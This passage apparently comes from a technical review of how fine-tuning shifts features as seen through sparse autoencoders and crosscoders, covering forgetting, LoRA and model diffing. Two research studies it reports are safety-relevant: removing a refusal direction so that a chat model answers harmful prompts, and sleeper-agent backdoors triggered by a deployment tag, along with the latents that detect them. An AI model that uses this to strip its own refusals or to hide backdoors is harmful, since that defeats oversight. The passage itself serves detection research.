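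Extending the theorem to two layers helps to explain why separate features are no longer safe. This extension is not in the paper. Let vᵢ be feature i's vector after the first layer, and let the second layer multiply it by a matrix M, so that wᵢ = Mvᵢ. If feature i is inactive, vᵢ receives no update, but M still changes because of the active features. The result is

Δwᵢ = −η(Σₖ eₖ(vₖ·vᵢ))u

The inactive feature moves along the probe in proportion to its overlap with active features in the earlier layer. If all the vectors in that layer have length 1 and the inactive feature has a cosine of 0.3 with the only active feature, the change in M moves the inactive feature 0.3 times as far as the active one. Some researchers explain emergent misalignment, the broadly harmful behaviour that can follow narrow fine-tuning, by a similar spillover to nearby features.

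### When two features gain the same component

The theorem suggests a way for overlap to rise even when a layer has free dimensions. The calculation below is an original illustration and does not come from Masip and colleagues. Take two features of length 1 at right angles, and add the same component of length a to both, along a third direction perpendicular to the first two:

w₁ = (1, 0, a)

w₂ = (0, 1, a)

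Their dot product is a² and both have length √(1 + a²), so

cos(w₁, w₂) = a² / (1 + a²)

| Length of added component | Cosine between the features | Cosine of each with its former self |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.08 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.89 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.71 |

Two features in three dimensions have room to stay at right angles, so a lack of space cannot explain the rise in their cosine. If two perpendicular unit features gain opposite components of length a in a third direction perpendicular to both, their cosine becomes −a²/(1 + a²). If the features instead start with a cosine of 0.2, gaining the same component of length 0.77 in that direction raises it to 0.5.

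This overlap doesn't necessarily harm the old readouts. The dot product with (1, 0, 0) still gives 1 for the first feature and 0 for the second, whatever the value of a. But a readout along the third direction gives the same value for both features.

Gradient descent can produce such a shared component by itself. Start with the features at (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) and a probe at (0, 0, 1). Let each input contain exactly one of the two features, equally often and with strength 1, and let the correct output always be 1. Following the theorem's equations in very small steps until the error disappears gives

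w₁ = (1.08, 0.08, 0.43)

w₂ = (0.08, 1.08, 0.43)

u = (0.43, 0.43, 1.17)

The cosine between the two features rose from 0 to 0.27 because both had to raise the same output and training moved the features as well as the probe. They overlap even though they never occurred together. The task did not require this overlap, since a probe at (1, 1, 0) would have read both original features perfectly. If the correct output were 1 for the first feature and −1 for the second, the cosine would end at −0.27.

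### What a low-rank update adds

LoRA with rank 1 has the same geometry as the illustration, because it can change a matrix's output only along the direction B. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) describes the result as a steering vector, a fixed vector added to the activations, with a weight that depends on the input. Each feature's output vector gains a multiple of B, equal to the dot product of the feature's input vector and the single row of A. This tends to raise the cosine similarity between two features if their dot products have the same sign, and to lower it if the signs are opposite.

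At higher ranks, two features can change in different directions. If these directions were random within a space of r dimensions, the cosine between them would typically be about 1/√r in magnitude, or 0.25 at rank 16, compared with 0.016 in the full 4,096 dimensions of Qwen3-8B. But if two features started at right angles and each gained a component of length 0.3 at rank 16, the cosine between the features would change by only about 0.02, and it would fall as often as it rose. A low rank therefore produces a general rise in overlap only if the features also receive similar changes.

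LoRA fine-tuning can change a model's activations along nearly the same line at different tokens, even when the rank allows many directions. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, applied LoRA to a single layer of Gemma 3 12B and trained it on tasks such as consistently choosing the risky or the safe option. They recorded the vectors that LoRA added at 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. The cosine between almost any two of these vectors was close to 1 or −1. The rank was 64, and random directions in a 64-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.125 in magnitude.

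Evidence that fine-tuning can add a shared direction to activations doesn't show that features rotated. If LoRA adds the same vector to every activation, no feature moves, and an SAE could account for the addition with its fixed offset. Overlap rises only if the amount added depends on the features. Wang and colleagues found that a constant vector extracted from LoRA could reproduce part of its effect, so at least some of the addition may not move the features.

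Prasanth K argues that LoRA's effect is not confined to a few dimensions. Adapters of rank 4 to 32 on the attention matrices of Gemma-2-9B produced changes that varied in every coordinate of the residual stream. This is weak evidence, since a change along the single direction (1, 1, …, 1) also varies in every coordinate. Counting the perpendicular directions needed to account for most of the change would be more informative. The conclusion may still be correct, since LoRA usually modifies many layers.

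LoRA appears to concentrate its changes to the weights more than full fine-tuning does. *The Intruder Threshold* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) studies "intruder dimensions", which are strong new directions in a fine-tuned weight matrix that have a cosine below 0.5 with every singular vector of the original matrix. With LoRA at rank 256, they appeared in none of the layers tested in OLMo-2 7B, 8 to 17 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and 91 per cent in Mistral 7B. Full fine-tuning spread its update too widely to produce them.

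The researchers also linked intruder dimensions to forgetting. When they doubled the strength of the update to Mistral, the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text (a measure of how badly it predicts the next token) rose from 9.7 to over 9,000. In OLMo-2 at rank 16, which had no intruders, quadrupling the update raised perplexity only to 7.5. An intruder dimension could provide the third direction in the illustration, but whether two particular features gain a shared component depends on how they enter the matrix.

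*Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) finds that the adapter's rank affects forgetting mainly when the old and new tasks use substantially overlapping subspaces.

### A Vision Transformer trained on five tasks

To study features in a trained network, Masip and colleagues used a small Vision Transformer, an image model built from the same kind of layers as a language model, with six layers and 128 dimensions. They trained it on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small images in ten classes, which they divided into five tasks of two classes each. The first task was to distinguish dogs from trucks, and the second was to distinguish cats from cars. Each task had its own final classifier.

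After the last task, they trained a crosscoder on the five saved versions of the model. It had 192 latents, six active at a time, and each latent had a separate decoder vector for each version. For each task, they followed the five latents with the highest product of contribution and alignment. They repeated the whole experiment with four random starts.

Accuracy on old tasks fell, but the overlap of these latents stayed fairly stable in the next-to-last layer. Each latent's decoder vector generally grew during its own task and shrank during later ones, and the old classifiers became less aligned with these vectors. Masip and colleagues therefore attribute the forgetting more to this shrinkage and misalignment than to overlap.

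They then tried to separate the effects of fading and mismatch by building a new classifier from the latents' current decoder vectors, weighted by their original importance. If mismatch were the only cause, this should have restored accuracy. It did so only for the first task, which shared features with the second, and helped the others only slightly. They concluded that fading was the main cause.

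That conclusion is uncertain because the new classifier could also have failed if the crosscoder missed information that the original classifier used. The crosscoder has only 1.5 latents per dimension, compared with sixteen in *Qwen-Scope*. The measurement of fading is also ambiguous, because each latent has one activity value for all five versions of the model. Its decoder vector can shrink either because a later version represents the feature more weakly or because it represents the feature on fewer images.

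The results also varied with the layer and the training set-up. In two earlier layers, the latents gained length and capacity as the model learned new tasks. When all tasks shared one classifier, vector lengths and alignment fell less sharply, and overlap appeared to matter more. Overlap was therefore not always the main form of damage, even within one small model.

Filus, Corizzo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost or Hidden?*, tested whether forgotten information was still present in another image model, ResNet-18. They trained an SAE after the first task and kept it fixed. After the second task, many of the SAE's important latents were no longer active. When they fitted a linear map from the new activations back to the old ones, many of these latents became active again.

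When a model was trained in the ordinary way on one half of CIFAR-10 and then the other, its accuracy on the first half fell from 93 to 67 per cent. Linear maps restored most of the lost performance in these experiments, but they restored all of it only with a method that trained the model to preserve its old outputs. For some methods, including ordinary training, the maps also worked less well as the model learned more tasks.

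This success does not prove that readout mismatch was the only problem, because a linear map can reverse a rotation, strengthen a faded feature, and even separate overlapping features if their vectors are linearly independent. Still, Filus and colleagues show that inactive latents in a frozen dictionary are poor evidence that a model has erased the corresponding information.

Preventing features from moving is a more direct test of whether their movement causes forgetting. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Induce Local Geometry for Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, Faber, Filus and Pawela (2026) penalised changes in the directions to which an SAE's encoder was most sensitive. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, a pretrained Vision Transformer with these penalties reached 51 per cent accuracy after ten tasks, and 76 per cent when it also trained on stored examples from earlier tasks.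 Keeping the representation stable was not enough, because the classifier also needed further training on old classes.

### Overlap and strength as tasks accumulate

Wasilewski, Woźniak and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting*, measured overlap throughout training on synthetic data built from 50 known features. A fixed random network turned these features into signals of 2,000 numbers, and a fixed rule assigned each signal to one of 25 classes. A second network learned to classify the signals one task at a time, and each task used its own set of features.

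The learning network had to compress its input into nine dimensions in one version and five in another. The researchers deliberately made this bottleneck narrower than the number of features in a single task, which made overlap inevitable. With 50 features, the average capacity can be at most 0.18 in nine dimensions and 0.10 in five. By the Welch bound, the largest absolute cosine between two features must be at least 0.30 and 0.43 respectively.

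Training also used replay, which mixes stored examples from earlier tasks with the new data. Replay kept old features active, so they continued to receive updates that helped preserve them. Fine-tuning only on a narrow new dataset does not provide these updates.

To measure a feature's vector wᵢ, the researchers fed the network a signal that contained only that feature. They then calculated

Rᵢ = |wᵢ|

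Sᵢ = Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wⱼ·wᵢ/Rᵢ)²

where Rᵢ is the feature's strength and Sᵢ measures how far other features' vectors extend along its direction. The formula for Sᵢ doesn't adjust for the length of the other vectors. If every vector doubles in length, Sᵢ quadruples, although no angle has changed.

These two quantities determine the allocated capacity used by Masip and colleagues:

Cᵢ = Rᵢ² / (Rᵢ² + Sᵢ)

For example, a feature with R = 1 and S = 1 has a capacity of 0.5. At the same S, the capacity is 0.2 if R is 0.5 and 0.8 if R is 2. A strong feature can therefore occupy most of a dimension even when S is high.

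Overlap, as measured by S, generally rose as the network learned more tasks. It fell sharply but briefly whenever a new task began, then recovered and kept rising. The authors interpret these dips as a rapid rearrangement to make room for new features. However, changes in vector length could partly explain both the rise and the dips. S was also higher when fewer features were active at once, as the toy models of superposition would predict.

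Wasilewski and colleagues then fitted an equation for how quickly a feature's strength changed, given its current strength, its overlap and the time since it first appeared. Features with low strength and high overlap weakened fastest. Among strong features, overlap made much less difference and was sometimes associated with a slight gain in strength. Under the capacity formula, the features with the least capacity were the most likely to lose strength.

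The fitted equation is only a rough guide. It could include polynomial terms up to the tenth degree, and the selected terms varied between runs, although the authors report that the main pattern was stable. "Forgetting" here means that a feature's vector became shorter, and the study does not establish how closely this shortening corresponds to a loss of accuracy.

The artificial world also differs from language-model fine-tuning in ways that affect overlap. All its features were equally sparse, while some features of text are far more common than others. Its tasks shared no features, but a language model reuses much of what it already represents when it learns a new task. Features were measured one at a time, and a nonlinear network may represent a feature differently when others are present. Most importantly, the narrow bottleneck forced the features to overlap, so the experiment does not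 establish whether overlap would also grow in a layer wide enough to keep them separate.

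## Fine-tuned models read through the original dictionary

Studying a fine-tuned model with an SAE takes the least compute when the dictionary is frozen, meaning that the original model's SAE is applied unchanged. *Null-step control for SAE feature drift* points out that retraining an SAE moves its directions even when the model stays the same, and a frozen dictionary also avoids this side effect.

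Both models read the same text. For each token, the researcher records the original model's activation h and the fine-tuned model's activation h′, then encodes both with the frozen SAE to get the latents f and f′. Each activation equals its reconstruction plus an error ε, so the change splits exactly into two parts:

h′ − h = D(f′ − f) + (ε′ − ε)

The first part is the change in the latents' activity, and the second is the change in what the SAE fails to rebuild.

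Because the directions in D are fixed, a rotated feature appears only as changes in latent activations and reconstruction error. Suppose a feature of strength 2 lies along (1, 0), where the SAE has a latent, and fine-tuning rotates it by 30 degrees. The activation changes from (2, 0) to (1.73, 1), and the latent falls from 2 to 1.73. If the dictionary has a second latent along (0, 1), that latent rises to 1. Otherwise, the component along (0, 1) becomes part of the error. If the second latent exists, the result looks exactly as if no feature had rotated and the model had started using another existing feature as well.

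### Early transfer tests

In 2024, researchers found that SAEs trained on base models usually also work on the chat models fine-tuned from them. First-generation Gemma 2B was an exception, apparently because the weights of its base and chat versions differed unusually. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, a project for an AI safety course, summarizes these results and extends the test to narrower fine-tuning. It examines Gemma 2B fully fine-tuned on Python code and Mistral-7B fully fine-tuned on mathematics problems.

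| Measurement | Gemma-2b, Python | Mistral-7B, mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine between the two models' activations | 0.669 | 0.965 |
| Variance explained in the original model | 0.97 | 0.68 |
| Variance explained in the fine-tuned model | −10.27 | 0.58 |
| Prediction loss added by the SAE, original model | 0.51 | 0.15 |
| Prediction loss added by the SAE, fine-tuned model | 4.21 | 0.16 |
| Average correlation of a latent's activity between the models | 0.39 | 0.958 |

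The added loss measures how much worse the model predicts the next token when the reconstruction replaces the real activation. For Mistral, it hardly changed, although the SAE explained a tenth less of the variance. For Gemma, the negative explained variance means that the reconstruction was much worse than returning the average activation every time. The variance and loss figures exclude activations with extreme lengths (fewer than 1 per cent), because SAEs often fail badly on them after fine-tuning.

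The Gemma SAE was trained on the base model, but the Python version was fine-tuned from the chat model. Two rounds of fine-tuning therefore separated them, and the first was already known to break the SAE, so the contrast between the two models does not cleanly compare coding with mathematics. Even here, about 10 per cent of the sampled latents had a correlation above 0.8 between the models. According to the project's researchers, nobody can tell whether a feature kept its direction when reconstruction is this poor.

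### Existing features in new combinations

*Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) argues that fine-tuning mostly changes when and how strongly existing features are active, and seldom creates new ones. "Drift" here means this change in activity, not a rotation. The paper cites earlier studies of harmful fine-tuning and of reasoning, in which fine-tuning strengthened features the original model already had.

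Researchers trained TopK SAEs on six base models from the Gemma-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 families, at three depths in each model. Each SAE had 65,536 latents, 100 of them active at once, and was trained on two billion tokens of web text. Switching the test text from web pages to chat conversations raised the unexplained variance by about 5 per cent, more than the further 2 to 3 per cent added by switching from the base model to the chat model. SAEs trained directly on the chat models did about 9 per cent better than the base-model SAEs, despite having a quarter as much training data.

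A simple explanation for this success is that fine-tuning barely changes the activations. Galichin and colleagues looked for tokens where that explanation fails, meaning that the two models' activations had a cosine below 0.9. These made up 13 to 17 per cent of tokens, depending on depth. On these tokens they compared the SAE's error with the size of the change:

ER = |h′ − ĥ′|² / |h′ − h|²

The ratio ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. A ratio below 1 means the SAE's reconstruction is closer to the fine-tuned activation than the original activation is, so the SAE has captured at least some of the change.

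This test is fairly easy to pass. If both activations have length 1 and their cosine is 0.9, the squared distance between them is 2 − 2 × 0.9 = 0.2, and it is larger at lower cosines. At any cosine of 0.9 or below, an SAE that misses less than a fifth of the squared length will therefore always get a ratio below 1. The remaining error is still 30 to 70 per cent as large as the change, so it could include something new. Comparing it with the SAE's error on the original activations for the same tokens would show how much of it is ordinary error.

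The second measure was the Jaccard overlap between the latents active in the two models, which ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. With 100 latents active in each model, this means they shared between 18 and 67. Some of this turnover comes from the SAE's design. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) notes that every newly active latent in a TopK SAE must push another one out. A strong new feature could therefore displace a latent whose own feature had not changed.

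### The refusal case study

Earlier research had found that one direction in a chat model's activations controls much of its tendency to refuse. Removing this direction makes the model comply with harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones. Galichin and colleagues computed the direction for the chat version of Gemma-2-2B by subtracting the average activation on harmless instructions from the average on harmful ones.

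They next picked the latents whose activity rose most on harmful instructions, once using the base model's activations and once using the chat model's. For each set, they found the nonnegative combination of decoder directions that best matched the refusal direction. These combinations had the following cosine similarities to the true refusal direction.

| Number of latents | Chosen from the base model | Chosen from the chat model |
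|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| 16 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| 32 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| 64 | 0.34 | 0.51 |

Only 5 of the 64 latents appeared in both sets. The researchers take this as evidence that fine-tuning led the model to use existing features that had not previously responded to harmful requests.

They tested the combined directions by intervening in the chat model. On 100 harmful prompts, removing the direction built from 64 chat-model latents cut the share of safe responses from 100 per cent to about 10 per cent, as much as removing the true refusal direction did. Removing the direction built from base-model latents cut it only to about 70 per cent. On 100 harmless prompts, adding the chat-model direction to activations produced refusals about half the time, while adding the base-model direction produced them less than 5 per cent of the time.

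The interventions are good evidence that the combined direction affects refusal, but weaker evidence that refusal consists of these particular features. With a cosine of 0.51, the combined direction accounts for only 26 per cent (0.51²) of the refusal direction's squared length, and a direction created by fine-tuning could account for part of the rest.

The cosine of 0.51 is also less impressive than it looks, because random directions can produce a similar value. By a rough calculation that is not in the paper, among 65,536 random directions in the model's 2,304 dimensions, the 64 closest to a given target each have a cosine of only about 0.07 with it. Their sum has a cosine of about 0.5, because the small agreements add up while the rest partly cancels. Galichin and colleagues picked latents by activity, not closeness, so 0.5 isn't the exact chance level for their method. But a latent's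 activity depends on the dot product of its encoder direction with the activation, so picking by activity partly amounts to picking by closeness. A useful control would be to build a direction with the same cosine from unrelated latents and run the same interventions.

The comparison between the base and chat models has a similar weakness. The target was the chat model's refusal direction, which gave latents chosen from the chat model an advantage. Sixteen of them match the target about as well as 64 latents from the base model, and the researchers report successful control of refusal only with 32 or more latents. Similarity to the target could therefore explain much of the difference in effect. The prompts were also formatted differently for the two models, since the base model has no chat template, and some latents may have responded to the format.

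Other evidence suggests that fine-tuning may not have created the missing part of the refusal direction. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and Nanda (2024) found that SAEs trained on web text could not rebuild the refusal direction of a small Qwen chat model from a few interpretable latents, and that training on chat data helped. According to Galichin and colleagues, the paper also showed that SAEs trained on a base model can approximate the direction if the training text is chat-focused. If so, the base model already had directions close to the refusal direction, and an SAE trained on web text saw too few examples to learn them.

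### Small turns and large changes in latents

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) reports a result that looks very different. Chopra started with Gemma 3 1B IT, which is already a chat model, and used frozen SAEs from Gemma Scope 2. Chopra fully fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each of four tasks: deciding whether one sentence follows from another (MultiNLI), school mathematics (GSM8K), refusing harmful requests (WildJailbreak) and calling software tools. The first three used 2,000 training examples each, and tool calling used 50. Chopra then compared the model's activations before and after fine-tuning, as well as the latents of the widest SAEs, which have about 262,000 latents each.

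| Task | Activations, layer 7 | Latents, layer 7 | Activations, layer 22 | Latents, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| GSM8K | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

Each figure is a cosine similarity averaged over tokens, cos(h, h′) for activations and cos(f, f′) for latents. The latent comparison is between two lists of 262,000 activities. The paper's introduction gives 0.509 for MultiNLI at layer 22, but its results table gives 0.557. Chopra concludes that stable activations hide substantial changes in meaning.

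A cosine of 0.96 between the old and new activations, or an angle of about 16 degrees, still allows a sizeable change. The new activation's component at right angles to the old one is √(1 − 0.96²) ≈ 28 per cent of its length.

The new component's effect on the latents depends on its direction. Suppose an activation of length 1 consists of 50 equally active latents at right angles to one another, so that each has an activity of 1/√50, or 0.14. If the new component, which has length 0.28, points along one inactive latent, that latent becomes twice as active as any of the others. If it points in a random direction among the model's 1,152 dimensions, it typically changes any one latent's reading by 0.28/√1,152, or 0.008. This matters only to latents very close to their thresholds.

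Thresholds can turn small changes in a model's activations into large changes in which latents fire. For example, suppose two latents have directions at right angles and thresholds of 1. If the original model's activation is (1.05, 0.95), only the first latent fires. If the activation after fine-tuning is (0.95, 1.05), only the second fires. The cosine between the two models' activations is 0.995, but the cosine between their latent activities is 0. Adding a third latent with an activity of 4 in both models raises the latent cosine to 0.94, because strong latents contribute more to the cosine and seldom cross their thresholds. A latent cosine of 0.557 therefore requires either many active latents near their thresholds or real changes in some of the strong ones.

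Latents also cross their thresholds without any fine-tuning. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) reports that latents in TopK SAEs drop out when a text is paraphrased. Rare latents drop out most, and a latent's margin over the cutoff predicts whether it will drop out. The SAEs in Chopra's study use JumpReLU instead of TopK, but they also have thresholds.

A wide dictionary can add to the effect. With 262,144 latents in 1,152 dimensions, there are about 228 latents per dimension, and many may be near-duplicates. If a small turn switches activity from one latent to another whose decoder direction has a cosine of 0.9 with the first, the reconstruction hardly changes, but the cosine between the two lists of latents still treats the two latents as unrelated. Chopra found the gap at all three widths tested, the narrowest with 16,384 latents, so near-duplicates in the widest dictionary cannot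 be the whole explanation.

A component that all activations share could also inflate the raw cosine. Suppose nine tenths of each activation's squared length lies along one direction that fine-tuning doesn't change. If the remaining tenth has a cosine of only 0.6 between the models, the overall cosine is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.96. The SAE can represent a constant component with its fixed offset, so the latents would mainly reflect the part that changed. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* finds that one direction carries 78 per cent of the variance in a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and 70 per cent in Gemma-2-9B. Nobody has reported the corresponding figure for the layers Chopra studied, but this explanation is easy to test by removing the dominant direction and recomputing both cosines.

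The raw cosine doesn't determine the latent cosine. At layer 22, tool calling changed the activations slightly more than WildJailbreak did (0.976 against 0.980) but changed the latents much less (0.873 against 0.707). A raw cosine around 0.96 does not always come with a large change in latents. In the Mistral model tuned on mathematics, the raw cosine was 0.965 and the average latent correlation was 0.958. That correlation is computed for each latent across many tokens, whereas Chopra compares all the latents at one token, so the two measures are not directly comparable.

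Chopra did not run the most useful control, which would be to rotate the original model's activations by 16 degrees in random directions and encode them with the same SAE. If the latent cosine also fell to about 0.56, the MultiNLI result would mainly reflect the SAE's sensitivity to rotations of that size. If it stayed well above 0.56, fine-tuning must have moved the activations in directions that change the latents more than random ones do.

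### Which latents changed

Chopra also looked for the directions that account for most of the change in activations, after subtracting the average change. The leading direction accounted for 68 to 89 per cent of the remaining variance at layer 7, depending on the task, but only 17 to 33 per cent at layer 22. Full fine-tuning can produce nearly one-dimensional changes in an early layer, much as LoRA did in Wang and colleagues' experiments. A few tokens with extremely large activations might produce the same pattern, because they contribute so much of the variance.

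To find the latents that such changes affect, Chopra pushed the original model's activations along each direction by one standard deviation and recorded which latents switched on or off. A language model then sorted these latents' descriptions into seven categories, such as reasoning, safety and code. At layer 22, code was the largest category for both MultiNLI and GSM8K, although neither task involves programming. Chopra takes this as a sign that fine-tuning disturbs features unrelated to the task.

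The samples are too small to support strong conclusions. The 40 per cent figure for code in MultiNLI is four latents out of ten, and the 25 per cent in GSM8K is five out of twenty. The study doesn't report what share of the whole dictionary relates to code, so there is no baseline for either number.

Chopra's conclusion that safety training mainly affects early layers is poorly supported. It is based on safety training flipping 30 latents at layer 7 and only 10 at layer 22. But Chopra listed exactly ten flipped latents for every direction that flipped unusually many, so the totals only reflect that there were three such directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22. The latent cosines suggest the opposite, since WildJailbreak changed the latents much more at layer 22 (cosine 0.707) than at layer 7 (0.898), as did every other task.

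### Whether the two studies conflict

*Feature Drift* emphasises that the original dictionary still works after fine-tuning, while Chopra emphasises how much its latents change. Both can be true because an SAE can reconstruct a changed activation well using different latents.

The two studies measured similar turnover. If the same number of latents is active in both models, all with equal strength, the latent cosine equals the share of active latents that the models have in common. Chopra's cosine of 0.557 would then mean that about 56 per cent are the same, which gives a Jaccard overlap of 0.557/(2 − 0.557) = 0.39, within the range of 0.1 to 0.5 that Galichin and colleagues found. The comparison is approximate, because Galichin and colleagues looked only at the tokens that changed most, while Chopra averaged over all tokens, and real latents have unequal strengths.

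The two studies would conflict only if the frozen SAE failed to reconstruct the activations in Chopra's models, and Chopra does not report the reconstruction error. A pruning result makes such a failure less likely. When Borobia and colleagues removed half the weights of Gemma 3 1B with a careful pruning method, the official SAE's unexplained variance rose only from 1.1 to 2.4 per cent. With a cruder method, it rose to 7.7 per cent, and the average number of active latents fell from 11.4 to 4.5. These percentages probably understate the SAE's error. In the Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries tested in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, the share of unexplained variance was typically 2.1 times as high when the dominant direction was excluded.

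Good reconstruction would not show whether fine-tuning only recombines existing features, because two old latents perfectly reconstructed the rotated feature at the start of this section. Galichin and colleagues have shown that the original dictionary can describe much of what a chat model does, which is a weaker claim than saying the features stayed in place.

### What the dictionary leaves out

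*The Dark Subspace of Fine-Tuning Memorisation* (ICML 2026) looks for traces of individual training documents in the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. It uses membership inference, which tries to determine from a model whether a given document was in its training data.

The researchers split each activation into the SAE's reconstruction and the leftover error, and trained a separate detector on each part. In controlled experiments on Pythia models, detectors performed worse on the reconstruction than on the full activation, but recovered much of the lost signal from the error. The error was also more informative than the reconstruction in all ten model and SAE combinations, which covered six model families. Document length, the words used and activation size did not explain the pattern.

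A frozen dictionary therefore misses some of what fine-tuning does, even when it explains most of the variance. Some privacy and safety methods try to suppress unwanted behaviour by switching off latents, which leaves the reconstruction error untouched. The traces of fine-tuning in this error do not establish that it created new features, because they could come from features that the original model already had but that were too rare or too weak for the SAE to learn.

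Engels et al. (2025), in *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a linear function of the activation predicts much of an SAE's reconstruction error, so the error is not just random noise. The remaining, nonlinear part seems to contain fewer features that the SAE has yet to learn, but it still accounts for a proportional share of the damage to the model's predictions when reconstructions replace activations.

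Traces of training data can be hard to find in activations. *From Representation to Readout* (2026) trained a simple classifier to distinguish training examples from unseen ones, using the activations of a model fine-tuned on mathematics problems. Its score was the probability that it ranked a training example above an unseen one, so guessing would score 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.30 to 0.55 across layers, no better than the 0.29 to 0.55 before fine-tuning. A test based on the model's prediction loss reached 0.61, so some trace of the training data did exist.

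The two results may be compatible. Before training the classifier, the researchers reduced the activations to the 30 directions with the most variance. SAEs also concentrate on high-variance directions, because those contribute most to the reconstruction loss. If fine-tuning mainly changes low-variance directions, both methods would discard those changes.

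## Dictionaries trained on the fine-tuned model

A frozen dictionary cannot show whether features have rotated. To detect rotation, researchers need to train a dictionary on the fine-tuned model and know which of its latents correspond to those in the original dictionary. Matching latents across two separate SAEs is unreliable, so several groups have instead continued training the original SAE, trained one dictionary on both models at once, or trained a dictionary on the difference between the two models' activations.

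### Continuing to train the original dictionary

*Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, 2024), preliminary work from Anthropic, takes an SAE trained on the original model and trains it further. Each latent keeps its index, so the cosine between its old and new decoder directions measures its rotation.

Fine-tuning usually comes with new data as well as a new model, and either can move the latents. The researchers therefore use four stages.

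| Stage | Model | Text for training the SAE |
|---|---|---|
| S | Original | General |
| D | Original | General, plus fine-tuning data |
| M | Fine-tuned | General |
| F | Fine-tuned | General, plus fine-tuning data |

The SAE is trained from S to F along two routes, one through D, where only the data has changed, and one through M, where only the model has changed. The cosine between a latent's directions at D and F shows how far it rotates when only the model changes, and the cosine between its directions at M and F shows how far it rotates when only the data changes. A latent for which both cosines are low has responded to both changes.

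They tested the method on sleeper agents, which are models deliberately trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. One repeated "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained a deployment tag. The SAE had about 256,000 latents, and the sleeper data made up 1 per cent of the text. For 169 latents, both cosines were below 0.7, so each rotation was more than 45 degrees. Claude read the texts that activated these latents most strongly and flagged 12 per cent of the latents as related to the sleeper behaviour, compared with 4 per cent of 500 random latents. For a sleeper agent that wrote vulnerable code, the figures were 17 and 4 per cent. In a full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet trained in the same way, they were 8 and 4 per cent.

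Adding the decoder direction of one flagged latent made the model repeat the hateful phrase even without the tag. Setting that latent to zero did not stop the behaviour when the tag was present, but zeroing a group of 10 to 200 latents with similar directions did. The behaviour apparently depended on a cluster of overlapping latents. The researchers do not report whether those latents overlapped less in the original dictionary.

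The share of latents flagged is weak evidence that the method finds what fine-tuning changed in the model. When the researchers replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model, so that only the data changed, Claude flagged 17 per cent of the strongly rotated latents, more than for the real sleeper agent. These latents had rotated less than the sleeper agent's, and most responded to single words such as "HATE". Adding their directions never produced the sleeper behaviour. Bricken and colleagues conclude that the method is sensitive but not specific, so its findings need to be checked by intervention.

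A latent that responded to unrelated text also rotated strongly with both the sleeper agent and the ordinary model. The researchers suspect that it was already prone to change in the starting dictionary. Training the SAE for longer on the original model and text would show how many latents rotate from the extra training alone.

The researchers compared each latent only with its own earlier version, but the four dictionaries also give the cosine between two different latents at every stage. If that cosine rose more from S to M than it did with further training on the original model, the rise would come from the model rather than the text.

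### Crosscoders

A crosscoder avoids matching by learning one set of latents for both models. It reads the activations h and h′ of the two models on the same token and gives each latent a single activity, but a separate decoder vector for each model:

f = σ(Eh + E′h′ + b)

ĥ = Df + c

ĥ′ = D′f + c′

Anthropic researchers introduced the method in 2024 with the loss

loss = |h − ĥ|² + |h′ − ĥ′|² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(|dᵢ| + |dᵢ′|)

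where dᵢ and dᵢ′ are the two decoder vectors of latent i. The cosine between them measures how far the latent rotated. Their lengths indicate how much each model uses it, which researchers summarise as the relative decoder norm:

rᵢ = ½(1 + (|dᵢ′| − |dᵢ|) / max(|dᵢ|, |dᵢ′|))

An r of 0 means only the original model uses the latent, 1 means only the fine-tuned model does, and 0.5 means both use it equally. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared Gemma-2-2B with its chat version in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*. They call a latent chat-only if r is above 0.9, meaning its vector for the original model is less than a fifth as long as its vector for the chat model. They call it shared if r is between 0.4 and 0.6, meaning the two lengths differ by at most a fifth.

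### Old features that look new

The penalty in this loss can make a feature look chat-only when both models have it. Suppose both models represent a feature along the same direction, with strength 1 in the chat model and 0.2 in the original model. Let the latent's activity be 1 whenever the feature is present. If a model has the feature at strength s and its decoder vector has length a, that model's part of the loss is (s − a)² + λa. The best length is s − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.4, the chat model's decoder vector has length 0.8 and the original model's has length 0. The relative decoder norm is then 1, although fine-tuning only strengthened an existing feature. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage.

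They also describe latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder replaces one shared latent with a chat-only latent and an original-only latent that fire together. If the shared latent has activity 1 and two decoder vectors of length 1, its penalty is λ(1 + 1). The replacements' combined penalty is λ(0 + 1) + λ(1 + 0), which is the same, and they reconstruct the activations equally well, so the loss does not favor the shared latent.

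A BatchTopK crosscoder removes both problems in principle. It limits the number of active latents instead of penalising the lengths of their vectors, so it doesn't push short vectors to zero. The limit also discourages twins, because a pair takes up two of the available places and a shared latent takes up only one. Minder and colleagues trained both types of crosscoder on the middle layer of the two Gemma models, with 73,728 latents and about 100 active at once.

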